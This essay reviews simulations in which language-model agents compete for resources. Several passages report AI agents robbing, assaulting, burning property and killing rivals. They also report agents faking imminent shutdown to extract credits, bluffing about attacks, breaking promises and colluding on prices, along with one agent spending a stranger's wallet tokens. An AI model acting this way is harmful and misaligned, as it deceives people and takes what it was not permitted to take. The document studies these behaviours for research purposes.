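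AI agents can write both software and legal arguments. If they make legal work equally cheap for both sides, the odds in a given case stay the same, but many more cases become worth bringing. At $200 a lawsuit instead of $20,000, a victim with an 80% chance of winning can sue over anything above $250, which would close much of the gap in protection against small thefts. But it would also pay to bring a claim for $20,000 with a 2% chance of success. The target might settle for $1,000 to avoid the trouble of defending itself, and an agent could send a thousand such demands in a morning. One advantage of lawsuits over most other fights is that they sometimes uncover the truth.

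The copyright dispute involves both trade and litigation. A few months after News Corp signed its deal with OpenAI, its Dow Jones division sued another AI company, Perplexity, for copying articles. Jurcys and Fenwick also describe the disagreement over what the rules should be. One US Senate bill would make AI companies liable unless they get consent before training on someone's work. The White House's recommendations of March 2026 treat such training as fair use and leave the question to the courts. Whether this copying counts as taking depends on which position prevails.

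This gives law-abiding agents a special reason to lobby. An agent that wants something illegal but won't break the law can still try to change the law, or help its owner change it. Skaperdas and Vaidya expect AI rules to be especially vulnerable to regulators who absorb the industry's way of thinking.

If courts make theft unprofitable, some conflict will probably shift to lawful forms, since owners would put their agents to work wherever the return is highest. This should still be a large improvement over anarchy. If the law secures 80% of what each party produces and leaves the rest open to legal dispute, each side would spend 10 units on conflict under the earlier formula, compared with 50 under anarchy.

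The law may not stop AI pricing programs from overcharging customers. Hadfield and Koh report that independent AI agents have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, much as a cartel would, both in experiments and in real markets. US law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement, and programs that each learn to charge more on their own may never have made one.

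## What language-model agents did when they could produce or take

Researchers can observe how agents treat property when there are no courts by putting them in a simulated world. They describe the world to a language model in a prompt, ask what its character does next, and repeat this over many turns. Agents hardly ever took anything in some of these worlds, but in others robbery was at first their most common action.

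### Farming, robbing and submitting

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. It gave each of nine agents 10 units of land and 2 units of food. An agent ate one unit of food a day, and once a day it could farm, trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. Farming 10 units of land produced 5 units of food on average. Before anyone had farmed, a robber could get at most 2 units of food from a victim, so farming was the better way to get food, although stolen land could increase later harvests.

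If the victim fought back, the odds depended on the difference between the two agents' strengths, as in Hirshleifer's difference form. Strength was fixed, and agents couldn't buy more. Most agents were similarly strong, so the stronger one typically won only about 56% of the time. A victim could instead submit permanently. The robber could then take whatever it liked, and was supposed to protect the victim from everyone else in return.

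All four runs with the standard settings ended with every agent under a single ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at first, and the last holdouts submitted by day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was a single ruler to 4% afterwards, and farming rose from 48% to 74%.

This looks like the hierarchy Hirshleifer expected to replace anarchy when anarchy broke down. But the rules made the peace hard to break, because nobody could take back their submission. Property also became secure only against neighbours, since the ruler could still take everything.

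Much of the agents' behavior was predictable from their prompts. Agents read that ethics did not restrain them, that a successful robbery would often bring more food and status, and that an agent short of food would rob next. An agent facing a robber received a further prompt with advice to fight unless it had already lost to that robber many times. An agent that followed these instructions would rob, fight, lose repeatedly and then submit, which is roughly what the agents did.

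Dai and colleagues also ran the experiment with 5 and 15 agents instead of 9, which made little difference to how often the agents robbed. The earlier formula for a shared pot predicts that arming would rise from 80% of resources with five claimants to 93% with fifteen (at m = 1), but it may not apply here because each robbery had a single victim. Memory mattered more. Agents that could remember only the previous day took over 90 days on average to settle under one ruler. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely answers, the agents only robbed and resisted. The "aggressiveness" score in each agent's prompt had hardly any effect.

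### Two agents with nothing to produce

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models on a grid where agents collect energy and die when they run out. In the most extreme test, there was no energy to collect. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units each, enough to stand still for 20 turns. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take what was left. The table shows the percentage of trials in which one agent killed the other. In the "game" version, the prompt included an extra sentence telling agents they were players in a simulation game.

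| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 |

(In their discussion, Masumori and Ikegami describe the two Gemini 2.5 Flash results the other way round.)

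The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but its percentages and standard deviations fit six per model and prompt. On that count, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six with the "game" prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap that large would appear about 8% of the time. Where a model never attacked in six trials, its true attack rate could still be as high as 39%.

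This test can't show how agents choose between producing and taking, because there was nothing to produce. An attack always killed the victim and didn't use up a turn, since an agent could attack and move at the same time. The Claude agents passed up a guaranteed gain, though it was only a few more turns of life.

A larger version, with energy to collect and up to 60 agents, is closer to the economic model. In it, GPT-4.1-mini agents never attacked. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and attacked occasionally, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agents attacked more when they shared less.

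Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's attacks reflect a survival instinct it picked up from human writing, and that calling the test a game weakened that instinct. The two prompts may instead have evoked different kinds of story, neither of which has much to do with managing a company's servers. Either way, one sentence changed GPT-4o's attack rate by about as much as swapping in another model would have, so a ranking of models under one prompt may not hold under another.

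Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o agents always headed for it when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed lethal poison. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still headed for it every time. A threat to destroy an agent might therefore deter some models but not others.

### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town started with ten agents and the same roles, rules and resources, and only the underlying models differed. Agents needed energy to stay alive, and credits to recharge it. They started with three credits each and could win more by presenting their recent work to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant.

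They could also steal. A theft took everything the victim held, up to ten credits, and the victim and any bystanders always learned who had done it. The rules forbade theft, assault and arson, but the agents had a tool for each. The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the experiment.

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
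| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| A mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

Towns with less crime didn't always have better survival. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they failed to do what they needed to stay alive. The Gemini town had by far the most crime, and none of its agents died.

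Thefts were a minority of the crimes. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues' figures for individual agents add up to 158 assaults or threats, 55 fires and 24 thefts. That makes 237 crimes, but the company's page lists 352, so the exact totals are uncertain. The Grok town had dozens of thefts, more than a hundred assaults and six fires, according to the blog alphai.cz (2026).

In a production-appropriation model, punching and arson make sense only as threats or punishments, because neither gives the attacker any of the victim's goods. But each agent also had to keep up an "influence" score, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, while adding that physical violence was criminal. Agents may have committed much of the crime to raise this score.

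Agents in the mixed town probably also gave away more credits than they stole. They gave away an average of 4.4 credits per agent per day, while the 24 thefts could have taken at most 240 credits in total.

In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours, and the second punched back. About an hour later, a third agent robbed the second, who demanded double the money back and threatened to put a bounty on the thief. These chains of retaliation continued until the town died out. Everyone knew who had robbed whom, so the chance of blaming the right party (q) was close to 1, yet retaliation failed to stop the crimes. One possible reason is that a punch or a threat did the thief very little harm.

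Retaliation doesn't always escalate like this. In *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated world, two agents repeatedly stole energy from each other, and one started a written record of the thefts. The paper reports that one agent then withdrew while the other kept watch for further attacks.

### Taking without stealing

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed fraud. An agent would falsely announce that it had run out of credits and was about to shut down, then ask others for a credit. Akkil and colleagues checked these pleas against each town's accounts and confirmed 18 false ones in the Claude town, 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town.

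These counts exaggerate the difference between models. A plea sent to five agents counted as five, and the 18 came from a few episodes. The Claude town also kept all ten agents for the full 15 days, while the Grok town lasted about four days. The model used to detect lies was a Gemini model, and it may have missed some in the Gemini town.

The Claude agents never used the tool labelled as theft, but some got credits by lying. This matters outside simulations, where opportunities to take something are rarely labelled as theft. For example, the OpenAI agent that spent tokens from a stranger's wallet had persuaded itself that this was acceptable.

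### Agents in mixed company

Some models behaved differently in the mixed town than they had alongside only copies of themselves. The table shows the percentage of each model's actions that were crimes.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, and conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it. The best evidence is that Grok's crime rate fell by more than 90%, but that figure comes from only three agents in one town, and they held just three of the ten roles that Grok agents had held in their own town.

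In the mixed town, a single Claude agent, Kade, was responsible for all the intimidation and theft that the company's page attributes to Claude agents. Another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade's only such acts in more than 4,000 actions were one threat against Flora and two thefts from it. The other Claude agent committed no crimes.

Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than picking up bad habits. The disarmament treaties in repeated games require roughly this kind of agent, one that never steals first but punishes those who harm it. That strategy didn't work here, since Flora set 12 fires two days later.

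Two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues counted in the mixed town. The town's third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed three, even though its role description included an instruction to manufacture conflict. Crimes made up 7.8% of Flora's actions and 0.6% of Anchor's. That is a thirteenfold difference between two agents on the same model in the same town, so an agent's model is a poor guide to what it will do.

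### Shared resources in larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups much larger than ten agents, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each of three games, they asked each model to write some strategies that were selfish and some meant to benefit the group, and then to turn them into code.

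In one of these games, players could take too much from a common stock, though none of the games let them rob each other. In each of 20 rounds, a player took either a modest amount or twice as much. The stock grew back completely if everyone took the modest amount, but was gone after one round if everyone took double. Over the whole game, a group that always took the modest amount therefore got ten times as much as a group that took double.

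Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. This fits the formula for many claimants, where each one bears only a small part of the loss it causes. The models were prompted to produce the selfish strategies, so the result is about which instructions would spread among users, not whether the models are selfish when nobody tells them to be.

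### Paid work and the power to assign it

Production was a weak part of the simulated towns, where agents earned credits by impressing one another. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) gave agents real work. Each world had six agents and offered three computer-security puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy. An agent started with 38 units, used 3 a day to stay alive plus a small amount each time it used its model, and dropped out when it ran out of energy. Agents could give energy away but could not steal it.

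Zhang and Shang ran 24 of these worlds, some with GPT models and some with DeepSeek models. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, worth 135 units in total. In 34 cases, the recipient couldn't have paid the next day's charge without the transfer, and 30 of those recipients survived it.

In a separate world without any work, agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing, although they had energy to give. Zhang and Shang conclude that accounts, messages and elections weren't enough to start an exchange economy in that world. But this was only one world, and two of the 12 main worlds had no transfers either, so the lack of transfers could easily have been chance.

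These were poor economies. Agents in the main worlds produced 944 units and used about four times as much, so they lived mostly on what they started with. The average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days.

Since nobody could steal, agents competed over who got to work. In half of the main worlds, an elected leader assigned the puzzles. In the other half, agents held the same elections, but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Leaders with real power gave themselves more of the work, and energy became more unequally distributed. But work went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter. As in *Artificial Leviathan*, having someone in charge reduced some kinds of waste but let that agent favour itself.

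Campaigning was the closest that agents in these worlds came to arming, and it counts as arming if the term is broad enough to include lobbying. In one election, a candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support. The candidate won, gave the puzzles to three other agents, and later admitted breaking the promise.

In four other worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Agents made only 1 transfer there, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. They still held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of work, and some agents went longer without work. Zhang and Shang describe this as a shift from keeping one another alive to controlling scarce work.

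However, nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds, and all of the increase in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. Because nobody died, these worlds also ran for the full 25 days, which left more time for elections. The competition for office is still striking, since the energy earned from the work no longer had any use.

### A game with armies

None of the simulations so far made agents spend resources on weapons. The game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to the guns-and-butter model. Each player builds industry and military units, and can attack one neighbour per turn. The larger force always wins, as it would with infinite decisiveness. Each side loses as many military units as the weaker side had, and the winner can then take one unit of industry for each military unit it has left.

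An attacker with 8 military units against 5 loses 5 of them and captures at most 3 units of industry. If the two kinds of unit are worth the same, the attacker loses more than it gains, although it does disarm the victim. Against a neighbour with only 2 military units, it loses 2 and captures up to 6. The game therefore rewards attacks on the weak, while attacks on near-equals bring heavy losses.

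When agents could see what their neighbours had, they attacked more often. This is what one would expect if they were looking for weak targets. More of the players also survived alongside one another, and they used up less of a shared environment on which all of them depended. (The researchers had falsely told the agents that green energy would restore it.)

Agents could also announce their next attack. These announcements made extinction less likely but didn't stop the fighting. Some agents lied about their plans even without permission to lie. When the researchers permitted lying, agents bluffed and misdirected more, but attacks on neighbours they had promised to leave alone didn't increase to a similar degree.

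### What the simulations tested

The table compares the five simulations in which agents competed for resources of their own.

| Simulation | Could agents produce? | Could they take? | Did arming cost anything? | What did the loser lose? | What did the researchers vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Yes, by farming | Yes | No arms, but a robbery used up the day's action | Food or land, and independence after submitting | Number of agents, memory, strength, prompts |
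| Masumori and Ikegami, extreme test | No | Yes | No | Its life | Model, one sentence of the prompt |
| Akkil and colleagues | Partly, through grants | Yes | No | Up to ten credits per theft | Model |
| Zhang and Shang | Yes, by solving puzzles | Only by controlling who worked | No arms, but each use of the model cost energy | Access to work | Model, leader's power, whether energy mattered |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Yes, by building industry | Yes | Yes | Military units and industry | What agents could see and say |

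None of these experiments comes close to testing the full economic model. They did not vary how much of the prize survives a fight, or let a defeated agent restart from a backup. The effects of making copying cheap and defeat harmless are still only predictions from equations.

The simulations also don't show whether incentives matter more than dispositions. Testing that would require varying the reward for theft and the model separately. Akkil and colleagues varied only the model, while Zhang and Shang varied the stakes but in a world without theft.

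### Prompts that offer a crime

The prompt in *Emergence World* told every agent that it could steal, but that stealing was illegal, risky and not recommended. The arson tool came with advice to use it only for a character driven to destruction, revenge or chaos. One role description told its agent to "take what you can". Another part of the prompt told agents to favour action over talk.

This could bias the results in either direction. Mentioning theft suggests it to an agent that might never have thought of it, but calling it a crime also makes it easy for a well-trained model to refuse. The Claude town may have a clean record partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoids tools labelled as criminal.

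A neutral prompt solves only part of the problem. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) tests agents running on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a grid world called the Survival Arena. The prompt leaves out all advice on strategy, cooperation and survival, but the agents still see a list of available actions, and including "attack" in that list suggests it as an option. In real cases like the OpenAI agent's theft from a wallet, nobody had given the agent such a list.

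Role-play adds to the uncertainty. Agents in *Emergence World* had names, jobs and personalities, and one Grok agent gave a speech about complacency as it threw a punch. A model playing a character may be writing what would make a good scene. An agent that manages someone's bank account has less reason to be dramatic, but it could also gain much more by taking.

### Few runs and older models

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one representative run. They say the broad pattern held across runs while the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claim about which model is safest. Ten agents in a town aren't ten independent observations, because one arsonist can change how all the others behave. Zhang and Shang handle this better by counting each world as one observation, so they have 12 for their main comparison.

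All these models are also less capable than the best ones available in December 2026. *Emergence World* used cheap, fast versions of each company's models because running the strongest ones for 15 days would have cost too much. None of the simulations used models like those that got through AISI's hardest test network.

Stronger models could behave better or worse. They would probably not starve through neglect, as the GPT-5-mini agents did, and they might see more easily when they were losing more from a feud than they gained. But they would also be better at taking things in ways nobody had thought to forbid. In the repeated security-dilemma game, Claude Sonnet switched from peace to war once it knew when the game would end. An agent that reasons well about consequences may keep the peace only while the rules make peace worthwhile.
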